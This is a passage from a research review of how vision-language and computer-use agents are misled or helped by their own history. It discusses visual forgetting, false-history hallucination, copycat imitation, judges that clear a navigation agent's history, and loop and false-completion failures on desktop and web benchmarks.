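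Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Remember-R1* that attention to the image declined less in correct answers than in incorrect ones. This is only a correlation, and a hard problem could cause both a steep decline and a wrong answer. Testing for a causal effect requires changing what the model can see.

### Removing the image, or showing it again

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) had QVQ-72B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, solve visual mathematics problems, then kept the first part of its reasoning and had it finish without the image. They excluded problems that the model could solve from the text alone. With the image present throughout, it got 43.1% right. Removing the image at the midpoint lowered its accuracy only to 40.9%, while removing it near the start lowered it by about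 20 points.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the second half. The model could also have finished reading the diagram by then, which would explain the result equally well. Sammani and Deligiannis take this second view. They also found that removing all image tokens partway through barely affected accuracy if done late enough, so they recommend it as a way to save memory. In some tests, this removed up to 59% of the input tokens. According to *Don't Blink* (2026), a decline in visual attention matters only when the task requires the model to keep referring to the image.

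Showing the image again tests whether a second look would have helped. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted the image at four points in the reasoning of three VLMs. Attention to the image jumped each time, and average accuracy rose slightly, by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" helped less. Still, some of the errors came from reasoning for too long. In one of the models, 55% of wrong answers involved misreading the image, and in about a third of those, the model gave the right answer when the researchers stopped it at some earlier point. That third probably overestimates the share of errors caused by reasoning for too long, because the model got several chances to be right.

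Visual forgetting is a poor explanation for the drop in the click task. After the agent misses with its first move, its trace contains only one thought and one command. If those take 100 tokens, the image's share of the tokens falls from 75% (1,500 of 2,000) to 71% (1,500 of 2,100). Such a small change seems unlikely to cut the recovery rate from an estimated third of misses to about one in fifty. The agent also writes a new thought at each step whether its trace is hidden or shown, so any forgetting within a step should affect both settings.

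Most studies of visual forgetting show one image, only at the start, but the program in the click task supplies a new screenshot after every move, which is the remedy that Tian and colleagues tested. Even so, the agent almost never corrected itself. Dilution could matter more after fifty steps, when the trace might be longer than the screenshot, but the single-click tasks end long before that.

### False answers earlier in a conversation

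A false statement can override the image even in a short context. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced a test of this with 4,973 image-question pairs. The model answers each question with no earlier conversation, after a conversation with correct answers about the image, and after one with a false answer. In one example, the picture contains a train, but the earlier conversation includes a false statement that it doesn't. The model then answers no when asked whether there is a train.

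Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs*. The model got 71.0% of questions right with no history, 88.7% with a correct history and 14.7% with a false one. It did well without the history, so it could see most of the objects.

The 2024 paper also proposed a remedy that works while the model generates its answer. The model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the image and the current question, and the software combines the scores. The second set gets more weight when adding the image to the question changes the prediction a lot. In Li and colleagues' test, this raised accuracy after a false history from 14.7% to 32.6%, but lowered it after a correct history from 88.7% to 83.9%, because the method also reduces the influence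 of useful history.

Li and colleagues therefore weaken only the suspect parts of the history. A separate model checks each earlier answer against the image, and the VLM then pays less attention to answers that the image doesn't support. The method also uses scores from a version of the conversation that keeps the earlier questions but leaves out the answers. Together, these steps raised accuracy to 91.2% after a correct history and to 48.3% after a false one, which is still 23 points below the model's score with no history.

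Newer models aren't reliably more resistant to a false history. On a second benchmark of five-turn conversations, a false history lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 8 points, from 73.5% to 65.2%. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 26 points, from 80.9% to 54.6%.

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the click task's model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, more harshly, using six-turn conversations in which the user's third question assumes something false about the image and the next two build on it. The model answered 43.1% of the first questions correctly but only 6.6% of the fifth. At the sixth turn, the user asked it to look closely at the image again, and it got 49.8% right. The sixth question may simply be easier than the fifth, but the model could clearly still use the image after the misleading text.

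Comparing answers with and without the history hardly helped in these conversations, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at the fifth turn from 3.2% to 3.3%. This is probably because the fifth question itself contains the false assumption, so removing the history doesn't remove the error. A click agent with a hidden trace has a similar problem within each step, because it still sees the thought it has just written. If it has written that the cursor is on the link, it will probably click next.

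Looking again helped in these conversations but not in the click task. One difference is that Jiang and colleagues' questions concern objects and their properties, while the click agent has to judge a gap of a few pixels between an arrow and a link. Asking a model to look again helps little if it can't see the detail any more clearly the second time.

### Testing the weighing of evidence on a click

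The explanation that best fits the click task is that a clear statement in the trace outweighs unclear evidence on the screen. It can apply even when the trace is short and the screenshot is fresh, and it doesn't require a general preference for text. It also fits the estimated recovery rates. When the trace is hidden, the screenshot alone leads the agent to move again in at least a third of the misses. Adding the trace's evidence that the move is complete would be enough to turn nearly all of those second moves into clicks.

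Pärssinen's golf test counts against it. A cursor farther from the target is stronger visual evidence of a miss, but errors didn't clearly become rarer as the distance grew. Perhaps the model often failed to find the cursor, so the distance made no difference. Or it may never have compared the cursor with the target. If the model reads the trace and goes straight to deciding what comes after the move, it weighs no visual evidence, and Barua and colleagues' formula would describe a choice that the model doesn't make.

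Yakovleva and colleagues measured only what the agent did, so their results can't separate these possibilities. To separate them, a researcher would need to measure the log-odds of clicking rather than moving at the second step, after a first move that missed. The measurement should be repeated with four inputs: the task alone, the task with the trace, the task with the screenshot, and the task with both. If the formula holds, the first three results should predict the fourth, and the prediction should shift toward moving as the cursor gets farther from the link. If the model skips the comparison, moving or erasing the cursor in the screenshot should hardly change the log-odds when the trace is present.

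## When clearing a navigation agent's history helps and when it hurts

An agent can also learn to rely on its history during training. In imitation learning, a model learns to act by predicting an expert's action at each step of a recorded demonstration. Experts often repeat an action many times in a row, so the model can predict most actions correctly by inferring the previous action from the history and repeating it, largely ignoring what it currently sees. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

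Their example is a car at a red light. The expert brakes until the light turns green, then presses the accelerator. On a recording of this, a model that always repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only at the moment the light changes. By the next moment, the expert's previous action is to accelerate, so the model is right again. On a real road, the previous action is the model's own, so a model that is braking keeps braking and never starts.

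Wen and colleagues expect the problem when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the history reveals them. With six simulated robots, they found that the imitators' next actions were easier to predict from their past actions than the experts' were. Some imitators of a running robot never started moving. The history still helped with five of the six robots, because a single observation left out the robot's speed.

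Testing a model on recordings it has not seen can miss the problem. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* that a copycat, a model that repeats its past actions, predicts well even on these recordings, so this isn't ordinary overfitting. The problem shows up only when the model drives, for instance when it brakes late for a pedestrian or doesn't brake at all.

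Copying the last action is only one such shortcut. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the wider problem to coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and expert demonstrations include few histories with mistakes. In one test, a simulated robot had to enter a password, and the researchers also trained it to track how many buttons it had pressed. Its tracking improved on new expert recordings, but on its own runs, tracking accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

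### Restarting from the same place with and without the history

*MOON* (2026) tests four VLM-based agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. At each step, an agent can move forward 25 centimeters, turn 15 degrees or stop. It receives the directions, the current camera view and a memory of what it has seen on the way.

The researchers ran each agent on 600 routes and counted it as having left the route once it was more than two meters away. They then ran the agent twice from the same position, once with its history and once with only the directions and the current view. The simulator is deterministic and the agents always chose their most probable output, so only the history differed within each pair. These are the success rates for all four agents together:

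| Where the agents restart | Pairs of runs | History kept | History cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the route, about halfway | 1,465 | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| Just after leaving the route | 915 | 13.7% | 28.6% |
| Ten or more steps after leaving it | 779 | 13.1% | 26.3% |

Clearing the history doubled the success rate just after an agent left the route but cut it by more than a third when the agent was on the route. Both effects held for each of the four agents.

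The measured loss from clearing the history while the agent is on the route is probably too large. The researchers took those positions from runs in which the agent never left the route, and the run that keeps the history is the rest of that same run. It was therefore guaranteed to stay close to the route, while the run with the cleared history was not.

### Replacing what the history shows

Deleting only the views from after the deviation raised the success rate from 13.1% to just 16.3%, so most of the harm probably doesn't come from pictures of the wrong corridor misleading the agent.

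The researchers then replaced the history with other material of the same length. This table shows how far each version fell short of clearing, at the 779 positions ten or more steps after the deviation:

| What the agent receives as its history | Points below clearing |
|---|---|
| Its own full history | 13.2 |
| The same history in shuffled order | 13.0 |
| A history from another building | 12.5 |
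| Its own history up to the deviation | 10.0 |
| Copies of the current view | 8.7 |
| Noise | 7.7 |

A history from the wrong building hurt the agent almost as much as its own history did. The content did matter on the route, where shuffling the history lowered each agent's score by 5 to 11 points and swapping it lowered the score by 6 to 20.

Longer histories also hurt more after a deviation. Keeping only the last two steps left the agents 3.5 points below clearing, and keeping the full history left them 13.2 points below. *MOON* therefore proposes that the agents respond more to the presence and length of a history than to what it depicts. The result with noise is weaker support for this than it looks, because an agent that has never encountered noise in its memory might do badly for that reason alone.

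Irrelevant context did less harm in the text experiments. Xiao and Yu's agents coped well with a long history of irrelevant searches, and the VLMs that Deng and colleagues tested mostly ignored unrelated passages. Training probably explains the difference, because the navigation agents learned their task from demonstrations that included histories and could have learned a shortcut from the history's length.

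### Behavioral inertia

To find out what the history changes in the agents' behavior, the researchers looked at moments when an agent had just moved forward and recorded whether its next group of actions contained a turn. They compared this with an expert that knows the shortest path from the same position. The table gives the share of cases without a turn:

| | On the route | Just after leaving it |
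|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31.0% | 1.9% |
| Agents, history kept | 49.5% | 48.1% |
| Agents, history from another building | 51.3% | 45.5% |
| Agents, history cleared | 20.4% | 10.9% |

An agent that has just strayed from the route nearly always needs to turn. Agents that kept their history still went straight about as often as they had on the route, which the researchers call behavioral inertia. It ranged from 33% for StreamVLN to 69% for NaVILA, and clearing the history reduced it in all four agents.

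Clearing the history made the agents turn more often everywhere, including on the route, where they then turned more often than the expert. So the lower figure after a deviation doesn't show that the agents had recognized their mistake. With an empty history, an agent's input resembles the start of a task, so the agent may just start looking for the way again. Likewise, the click agent may have just aimed again when its trace was hidden.

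Inertia fits the broader account of Sobol Mark and colleagues, in which a model can rely on any feature that correlated with the expert's actions in training, better than it fits the copycat problem. It resembles the copycat problem in that the agent keeps doing what it was doing, but copies of a single view still caused about two-thirds of the harm, even though they show no movement to imitate. The researchers did not retrain the agents to test the broader account, so the cause remains a hypothesis.

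### A judge that decides when to clear

An agent outside the simulator doesn't know the correct route, so it can't tell exactly when to clear its history. Clearing also doesn't reliably help. Doing so just after a deviation fixed 195 of the 790 runs that failed with the history, but caused 58 of the 125 that succeeded with it to fail.

*MOON* addresses both problems with two small additions to a fifth agent, which is built on Qwen3-VL-4B and whose own weights stay fixed. One is a judge that estimates whether the agent is lost, using the directions, the current view, up to eight earlier views, up to twelve recent actions and the agent's proposed next moves. Its training labels came from the simulator. A position counted as lost if the agent was off the route and would still be off it at at least half of the checkpoints over the next 15 steps, so a brief detour did not count.

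At each decision, the judge's score is

m = log [P(lost) / P(not lost)]

and the program clears the history when the average of the last three scores exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold for R2R-CE, the main benchmark, the researchers took 635 runs that the agent had completed successfully and sorted them by the highest average each had reached. They wanted to interrupt at most 10% of successful runs, so they used the score in position ⌈(635 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 573. That score was 2.54, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 that the agent is lost. The 10% limit holds for new runs that are statistically like those 635. In unfamiliar buildings, the judge interrupted 13.0% of the runs that would have succeeded, and 56.3% of those that would have failed.

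The second addition is a recovery policy, an extra set of weights that takes over once the program has cleared the history. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning. The policy made eight attempts from each starting position and earned a reward for reaching the goal, with a larger reward for a shorter path. This kind of training needs some successful attempts to learn from, and clearing the history provided them. In a separate test with the original four agents, at least one of eight varied attempts succeeded from 61.6% of positions when the history was cleared, compared with 30.3% when it was kept.

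With both additions, the success rate rose by 5.2 points on R2R-CE, from 63.8% to 69.0%, and by 6.0 points on a second benchmark, RxR-CE, from 64.9% to 70.9%. Of the 1,839 runs on R2R-CE, 164 changed from failure to success and 68 from success to failure. The researchers chose the thresholds that scored best on the same test routes, so the gains are somewhat overstated. The other thresholds they tried gave gains of 2.1 to 4.1 points.

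The timing of the clearing mattered a great deal. This table compares three ways of choosing it on R2R-CE, where the unmodified agent succeeded in 63.8% of runs:

| What triggers the clearing | Clearing only | Clearing and recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.2% | 60.4% |
| The judge | 65.6% | 69.0% |
| The agent's true distance from the route | 69.0% | 71.2% |

Random clearing interrupted as many runs as the judge did, at similar points, and the agent did worse than when it kept its full history. This result is better evidence than the paired runs on the route that clearing at the wrong time does harm, because the researchers didn't select the randomly cleared runs for having gone well.

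Clearing the history alone accounts for only 1.8 of the judge's 5.2 points. When the recovery policy took over with the old history still in place, the success rate was 67.4%, not significantly below the full system's 69.0%. So a suitably trained agent can cope with most of a history that would hold back an untrained one. The judge copes too, since it reads much of the same history and still detects more than half of the failures.

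### From corridors to web pages

In both the click task and the paired navigation runs, an agent that has gone wrong recovers more often without its history. The paired runs also show that clearing the history hurts an agent that is on course. The click task couldn't show this because Yakovleva and colleagues chose tasks in which the history is useless.

Some evidence from graphical interfaces suggests that clearing the history can hurt. *Less is More* (2025) tested a small VLM on AITW, a dataset of recorded phone tasks. The model chose the right action in 62.5% of steps when given only the current screen, 66.0% when also given the last four actions, and 69.0% when the four earlier screenshots were added as well. But the recordings mostly show tasks going well, and a model that just copies its past actions would also do well on them. The test therefore barely measures the harm that history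 can do after a mistake.

A web agent loses more than a navigation agent when its history is cleared. The agent in *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps all its past reasoning and the browser's text feedback, but only the latest screenshot. Its 13 actions include typing, scrolling and switching tabs. Clearing its history would delete every price or search result that it had noted and could no longer see. A navigation agent can often find its way again from the written directions and the current view.

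The text in a web agent's record can also contain false statements, such as that the cursor is on a link. Camera views contain no such statements, so the finding that content hardly matters after a deviation may not apply to web agents. The reliance on length may not apply either, at least to the model in the click experiment, which wasn't trained on that task. Agents trained on recorded browsing runs are more likely to rely on length. Yang and colleagues report that MolmoWeb was trained on about 278,000 such runs.

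Text agents can benefit from having their history cleared on a fixed schedule, without a judge. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) let the history grow to twelve rounds, deleted all but the latest, and let it grow again. Across eight simulated environments, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9. In an online shop, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 23.3 to 44.4, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 45.5 to 39.8. A schedule that helps on average can still lower a particular model's score on a particular task.

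A judge for web pages would need training labels, but a web task usually has no single correct route from which to measure distance. Labels for the missed mouse move would be easy to produce, because the saved pages in the click benchmark include the target's position. To label a wrong turn in a long search, someone would have to decide which pages count as off course.

An agent can also decide for itself when to clear its history. In *Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026), a search agent can call a tool that clears its context whenever it judges that a search has stalled. It first writes a summary of the evidence and failed ideas worth keeping, then continues with only the question and that summary. This worked better than automatic compression in the paper's tests, but it depends on the agent noticing that it is stuck.

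Clearing also can't help an agent that would make the same plan again. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 models retry browser puzzles in which a careless move can make the board unsolvable. After a restart, the models had either no record of the failed attempt, the full record or their own summary of it. None of the 126 retries solved the puzzle, and 79% of those in the main comparison ended in exactly the same dead end. The restarted puzzle shows the same board, so, as with Gumaan's deleted tool calls, little in the input leads the model to act differently. A navigation agent, by contrast, has moved by the time it clears its history, so it sees a different view.

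## Loops, false success and the need for history in full web and desktop tasks

Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the model in the click experiment, clicked the right element in about 87% of runs with its trace visible, but it completes very few full desktop tasks. *OpenCUA* (2025), a paper on training open models to use a computer, lists the model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified as 3.0% with a limit of 15 steps and 3.9% with a limit of 100. OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications, such as reopening the last closed browser tab. A script checks whether the agent has left the computer in the right state.

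A full task adds many causes of failure unrelated to the trace. For example, an agent that doesn't know the spreadsheet function VLOOKUP can't use it to fill in a table. Fine-tuning on recorded computer tasks raised the same model's success rate to 34.8%, even though the agent's past actions were still in its input. The success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of distraction, and it is more useful to look at how agents fail.

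### Repeated actions and false claims of completion

Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, varied how much history two small open agents, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and OpenCUA-7B, received on OSWorld and sorted the outcomes. At each step, the agent saw the task, the current screenshot and 0, 1 or 4 past steps, each made up of a screenshot and the agent's response to it. It had at most 50 steps and could end the task earlier with the action DONE.

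In nearly every setting, most failures occurred because the agent repeated an action or a short cycle of actions without making progress, or because it output DONE before the task was complete. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B was more prone to loops, while OpenCUA-7B more often stopped too early. When the agent kept more past steps, fewer runs reached the step limit, but this mostly led to more false claims of completion rather than more successes.

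Trace-driven bias could produce this pattern, because an agent that sees a list of things it apparently did may conclude that it has finished. A more ordinary explanation is that without a history, an agent may never conclude that it has finished, so it continues until the limit. Having a history lets the agent stop, but it will sometimes be wrong to do so.

Removing past steps removes their screenshots as well as their text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the trace. The prompt that Lee and Choi print also has a separate field for previous actions, so the agent may have seen some of them even when no past steps were kept.

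One of their examples closely resembles the missed move in the language-link example. OpenCUA-7B had to share a document by email. At step ten, the document was attached to an open message and the Send button was visible, but the agent output DONE and claimed it had shared the document. It had apparently tried to click Send earlier and missed. If so, its record contained a click meant for the Send button, while the screenshot showed the message still unsent.

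The record didn't make this mistake inevitable, though. When the program sampled four more responses from the same input, three were clicks on Send.

### Telling the agent that it is stuck

A natural remedy for a loop is to point it out to the model. Lee and Choi tested this on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, using the same model to write the feedback. Before each action, the model reviewed its recent steps and the screenshot. If it judged that it was stuck, the program added a warning to the next prompt. The warning contained the evidence for the loop, a list of actions to avoid, a suggested alternative and, finally, an instruction to change approach.

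After such a warning, the agent repeated the exact action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of cases ended in failure. The feedback often didn't help the agent find an alternative. In one case, the agent had repeatedly tried to turn on a switch, and the feedback just restated the instruction to turn it on.

False claims of completion were similarly persistent. In a second test, the model checked each DONE against the screenshot and the recent steps. When it rejected a claim, it told the agent what evidence was missing, but the agent claimed completion again in 73.4% of these cases.

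The 61.5% doesn't show how well the warning worked, because that would require the rate of repetition in the same situations without a warning. The success rates on full tasks are more informative:

| What the program adds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.3% |
| Written advice before every action | 33.3% |
| Written warning about loops | 37.0% |
| Written rejection of false completion | 34.2% |
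| Both the warning and the rejection | 35.8% |
| Filtering of sampled actions | 38.8% |

The loop warning may have helped slightly, but the other written feedback did not. The averages cover three to five runs of the benchmark, but the result for advice before every action comes from only one run.

One possible reason is that the warning lists the actions to avoid and so repeats their text, as Gumaan's error messages did. Lee and Choi did not test whether the list encourages repetition. They attribute the poor results to small models' limited ability to turn criticism into a different action.

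### Sampling four actions and filtering out repeats

CANDID instead uses the fact that a model can produce several different actions from the same input. It intervenes when an agent appears to be stuck:

1. A set of rules compares the proposed action with the last five. It flags, for instance, a third click within 80 pixels of the same place or a third identical key press.
2. The model looks at the screenshot and recent steps and judges whether the agent really is stuck. If not, the program runs the proposed action.
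3. If the agent is stuck, the model generates four new actions. It does so at a higher temperature, a setting that gives less probable outputs a better chance.
4. The program removes invalid actions, duplicates, DONE and anything that would continue the loop. If several actions remain, the model chooses one. If none remain, the program runs the original action.

In one run, the agent kept pressing Ctrl+V even though the clipboard was empty. In another sample from the same state, it typed the web address directly.

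A second rule deals with false claims of completion. When the agent outputs DONE, the program samples four more responses and accepts DONE only if all the valid ones agree. Lee and Choi used both rules for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, only the loop filter for Qwen3-VL-8B and only the DONE rule for OpenCUA-7B, based on how each model behaved in earlier runs. The table gives the percentage of 361 tasks completed, averaged over five runs of the benchmark:

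| Agent | 50 steps: original | With CANDID | 100 steps: original | With CANDID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 35.3 | 38.8 | 35.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.8 | 34.8 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 27.2 | 31.1 | 26.1 | 30.6 |

Doubling the step limit made little difference to the original agents, as we would expect if they spend the extra steps in loops. At 50 steps, CANDID let Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B complete about 13 more tasks.

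Each rule tends to turn one kind of failure into the other. The loop filter alone led to more false completions, and the DONE rule alone led to more runs reaching the step limit. Using both reduced the runs that reached the limit from 135 to about 117, but false completions still rose from 97 to 105. For OpenCUA-7B with a limit of 100 steps, the DONE rule cut false completions from 241 to 172, but the runs that reached the limit rose from 19 to 65.

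Agreement among samples is also a weak test of whether a task is complete. In one analysis of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the agreement rule accepted DONE on 233 tasks, but the agent had failed 101 of them. The samples all come from the same input, so a misleading record can affect all of them.

The filter can also interrupt an agent that is making progress. In a task that included installing Miniconda, Qwen3-VL-8B kept pressing Enter while a license agreement scrolled past. The rules flagged the key presses, the model confirmed that it was stuck, and the program typed "n" instead. That ended the repetition, but pressing Enter is a normal way to page through a long license in a terminal, and answering no to a license usually cancels the installation.

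Unlike Gumaan's ban on repeated calls, CANDID helped agents complete more tasks, perhaps because its model generates several complete actions before the program discards the repeats. Even so, in one analysis, the agent failed 158 of the 192 tasks on which the loop filter intervened.

CANDID leaves the old steps in the input and adds a written warning about the loop to its prompt for new actions. The improvement therefore shows that a different action was often available despite the history, but not that the history caused the loops. When the program sampled four new actions to escape a loop, all four differed from one another in 48% of cases and were identical in only 8%. Most of the variety was in details such as where to click, since all four were the same type of action in 84% of cases.

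### Click loops on live websites

The web agent in *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also gets stuck. It is a version of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on steps from automatically collected browsing runs. At each step it receives the task, the current screenshot and a list of its previous actions, but not its earlier thoughts.

Tang and colleagues sorted 100 of the agent's runs on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, into non-overlapping categories. In 29 runs, the agent clicked the same coordinates at least four times while the page stayed the same. In another 22, it went back to the previous page at least three times, and 20 ended with at least five scrolls in a row. These three kinds of repetition account for 71 of the 100 runs.

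The three categories may overstate how often repetition made a run fail. Only 11 of the 100 runs ended cleanly, but the agent's success rate on the whole benchmark was 33.3%. The sampled tasks may have been unusually hard, or the automatic judge may have passed some runs despite the repetition. Repeated scrolling can be legitimate on a long page, so the 29 click loops are the clearest failures.

Tang and colleagues describe the click loop as a gap in perception, in which the agent misses its target and doesn't notice that nothing happened. Loops can occur even when the agent's earlier thoughts aren't retained, since here it had no earlier sentence such as "I have opened the menu" to mislead it. The list of actions could still have contributed. After three failed clicks it contains the same coordinates three times, which could encourage a fourth click, as repeated failures did in Gumaan's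 office.

But the same list could have helped the agent escape the loop. Three identical clicks and an unchanged page are good evidence that the click doesn't work. An agent that clicks again may be copying the list or ignoring it.

### Loops from ignoring the history

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ProBench*, favor the explanation that agents ignore the list. They gave agents more than 200 tasks in 34 phone apps and allowed at most 15 steps per task. To save time, they stopped a run and counted it as a failure if the agent output the same action five times in a row.

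They report what share of failed runs ended without a claim of completion, and what share of those they had stopped early. Multiplying the two gives the share of all failures that ended in five identical actions:

| Model | Tasks completed | Failures that ended in five identical actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.1% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 36.9% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.6% | 62% |
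| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8.8% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.1% | 60% |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the model used in the click experiment, has the highest rate of the five. It usually treated a failed move as complete in that experiment, and most of its failures in the phone apps ended in repetition.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to find apartments in New York City and show only those with three bedrooms. It applied the filter correctly, then kept clicking the filter button as if it had not. The record of its actions would have shown that the filter was already applied, but Yang and colleagues conclude that the model failed to use that record.

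Search boxes caused similar trouble for agents trained specifically for graphical interfaces. Clicking a search box often changes almost nothing on the screen, even though the user can now type. The agents clicked the box, saw nearly the same picture and clicked it again. Here the trace is a better guide than the screenshot, unlike in the language-link example, where the trace implied a success that hadn't happened.

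*ProBench* also includes tasks for which the final screen isn't enough to judge success. For instance, an agent asked to buy the cheapest wireless mouse has to sort the results by price, but the purchase page doesn't show whether it did. Every model that completed any tasks did worse on these than on tasks that can be judged from the final screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, completed 27.9% of these tasks and 45.6% of the others. These tasks may also be harder in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how well the models use their history.

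Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, studied the problem more directly in *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents*. They found that agents often reason about each screen as if it were the first, although their input includes a text record of the earlier steps. Telling the model in its prompt to pay attention to that record could make its results worse. Prompting therefore doesn't reliably make a model use its history, just as the behavioral guidance in the click experiment didn't reliably make a model use the screen.

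Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model with 3 billion parameters to mention earlier steps in its reasoning. The reward for each response was

r = f × (a + 0.2m)

where f is 1 if the format is correct and 0 otherwise, a rewards the correct action, and m is 1 if another model finds information from earlier steps in the written reasoning. On AITW, the dataset of recorded phone tasks, the trained model chose the right action in 70.2% of steps, compared with 65.4% for its base model after the same final fine-tuning. The full training method also included extra practice in reading screens and hints about past errors, so the reward for using the history accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

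The reward for m also does not require the record to be true. In the language-link example, the thought "I have moved the cursor to the link, so I click" would earn that reward. The wrong click would earn less for the action, but the tasks come from recorded demonstrations, which seldom include a false record. A model can learn from such data that its history is useful without learning when to doubt it.

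Neither paper tested whether changing the record would change the loops. A more direct test would hold the screenshot constant and vary how many earlier clicks on the same element appear in the record. The agent would be copying its record if each added click made another more likely, and ignoring the record if the number made no difference. An agent that used the record well would become less likely to click again as the number grew.

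### What more screenshots add

Results from training give stronger evidence that agents need some history. *OpenCUA* fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 7,000 recorded tasks with one, three or five screenshots in the input, then tested it on OSWorld. The model did substantially better with three screenshots than with one. Using five brought little further improvement but added about 3,000 tokens to the input and slowed learning, so *OpenCUA* settled on three.

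The researchers' explanation is that an agent working only from screenshots needs more than one to see what its actions changed. Screenshots from before and after a click can show that nothing happened. With only the latest screenshot, the agent has to rely on its written record or start again from what it sees.

This doesn't contradict the click experiment. Yakovleva and colleagues hid or showed the text of the trace, while the OpenCUA researchers varied the number of screenshots. Old screenshots don't contain the agent's claims about what it did, and they can show that those claims are wrong. Training also matters, because each version of the model learned to use the number of screenshots it received.

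A model may be able to learn to rely on a record of its actions in place of some screenshots. *HiconAgent* (2025) trains a model on two versions of the same input, one with the full history and one with the past actions but not the past screenshots. The training encourages the model to respond similarly to both. This saves computation with only a small loss of performance on recorded navigation tasks. In those recordings, however, past actions nearly always worked. The missing screenshots would matter most after a failed action, because the action list looks the same whether or not the action succeeded.

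Failed runs also tend to be longer, which makes it hard to tell from ordinary use how a long history affects an agent. With a limit of 100 steps, OpenCUA-72B took about 17 steps on average when it succeeded and 41 when it failed. A long history might have contributed to some of those failures, but an agent that is already failing also takes more steps.

### Keeping past actions without past thoughts

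OpenCUA also tested what the text record should contain. Its agents can write in three formats. The shortest has only the command and a description of the action. The middle one adds a thought, which may include a plan and a check of the previous step, and the longest also describes the screen.

For the current step, OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B did best when it wrote a thought before acting but didn't describe the screen. On OSWorld with a limit of 15 steps, it completed 18.5% of tasks this way, compared with 16.9% when it wrote only the action and 17.6% when it wrote both a screen description and a thought before acting. The descriptions often included elements unrelated to the task, which the researchers suggest could mislead the model.

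Keeping old thoughts, however, did not help. With three screenshots in both cases, the version that kept old thoughts lagged behind the one that kept only old actions. The researchers write that old thoughts "may introduce hallucinations that distract attention" and make training less efficient. So although their agents write a thought at every step, the program drops it before the next one.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to answering the question the click experiment left open, whether the thoughts or the actions in a trace harm the agent's performance. The result suggests that the thoughts are at least partly to blame. But the researchers didn't check which sentences misled the agent or whether those sentences made it ignore the screen, so the distraction they mention is only a plausible explanation. A longer record could also have made the task harder for a small model to learn.

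Retained thoughts add up quickly in full tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a newer agent, gives averages of 14.2 steps per task and 253 output tokens per step on OSWorld-Verified. Keeping all of this text would take about 3,600 tokens by the end of an average task, more than twice the size of a 1,500-token screenshot and far more than the short traces in the click task.

Dropping thoughts can also lose facts that the agent wrote down, such as a price. If the agent keeps only three screenshots and a list of actions, it loses the price once that page is no longer among the screenshots, unless an action description mentions it. According to the OpenCUA paper, its agents' thoughts include a memory of earlier steps, which partly makes up for the shorter record. But the agent has to reconstruct that memory each time from the actions and screenshots it still has, because it can't see its earlier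 thoughts.

A program could keep such facts in a separate list of notes and drop the rest of the thought. It would keep the price, for example, but drop a claim such as "the cursor is on the link". It is hard to decide which sentences are facts worth keeping. "I have added the item to the cart" could be useful later if it is true, but could keep misleading the model if the click missed.

### How far this applies to stronger agents

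Most of these agents are weak by the standards of late 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company's copy of the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. That is more than twice the success rate of the agents that Lee and Choi tested on the original benchmark. An agent that completes most of its tasks must avoid most loops and false completions or recover from them.

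Strong agents can still get stuck. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses more than 67,000 human annotations to assess what agents do during a task as well as whether they complete it. In one case, Claude Opus 5 Max went 59 steps without progress while performing actions irrelevant to its goal. It's unclear from this example whether the model was misled by its history, lost track of it, or didn't know how to continue.

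The OpenCUA result on old thoughts may not carry over to such models either. It comes from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and stronger models may write more accurate thoughts and use them better. Anthropic's advice to keep its newest models' earlier thinking conflicts with OpenCUA's design. To measure how earlier thoughts affect a leading model, a researcher would have to run the same tasks with and without those thoughts in the input, keeping the past actions and screenshots the same.

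## Training a model to check the screen despite its history

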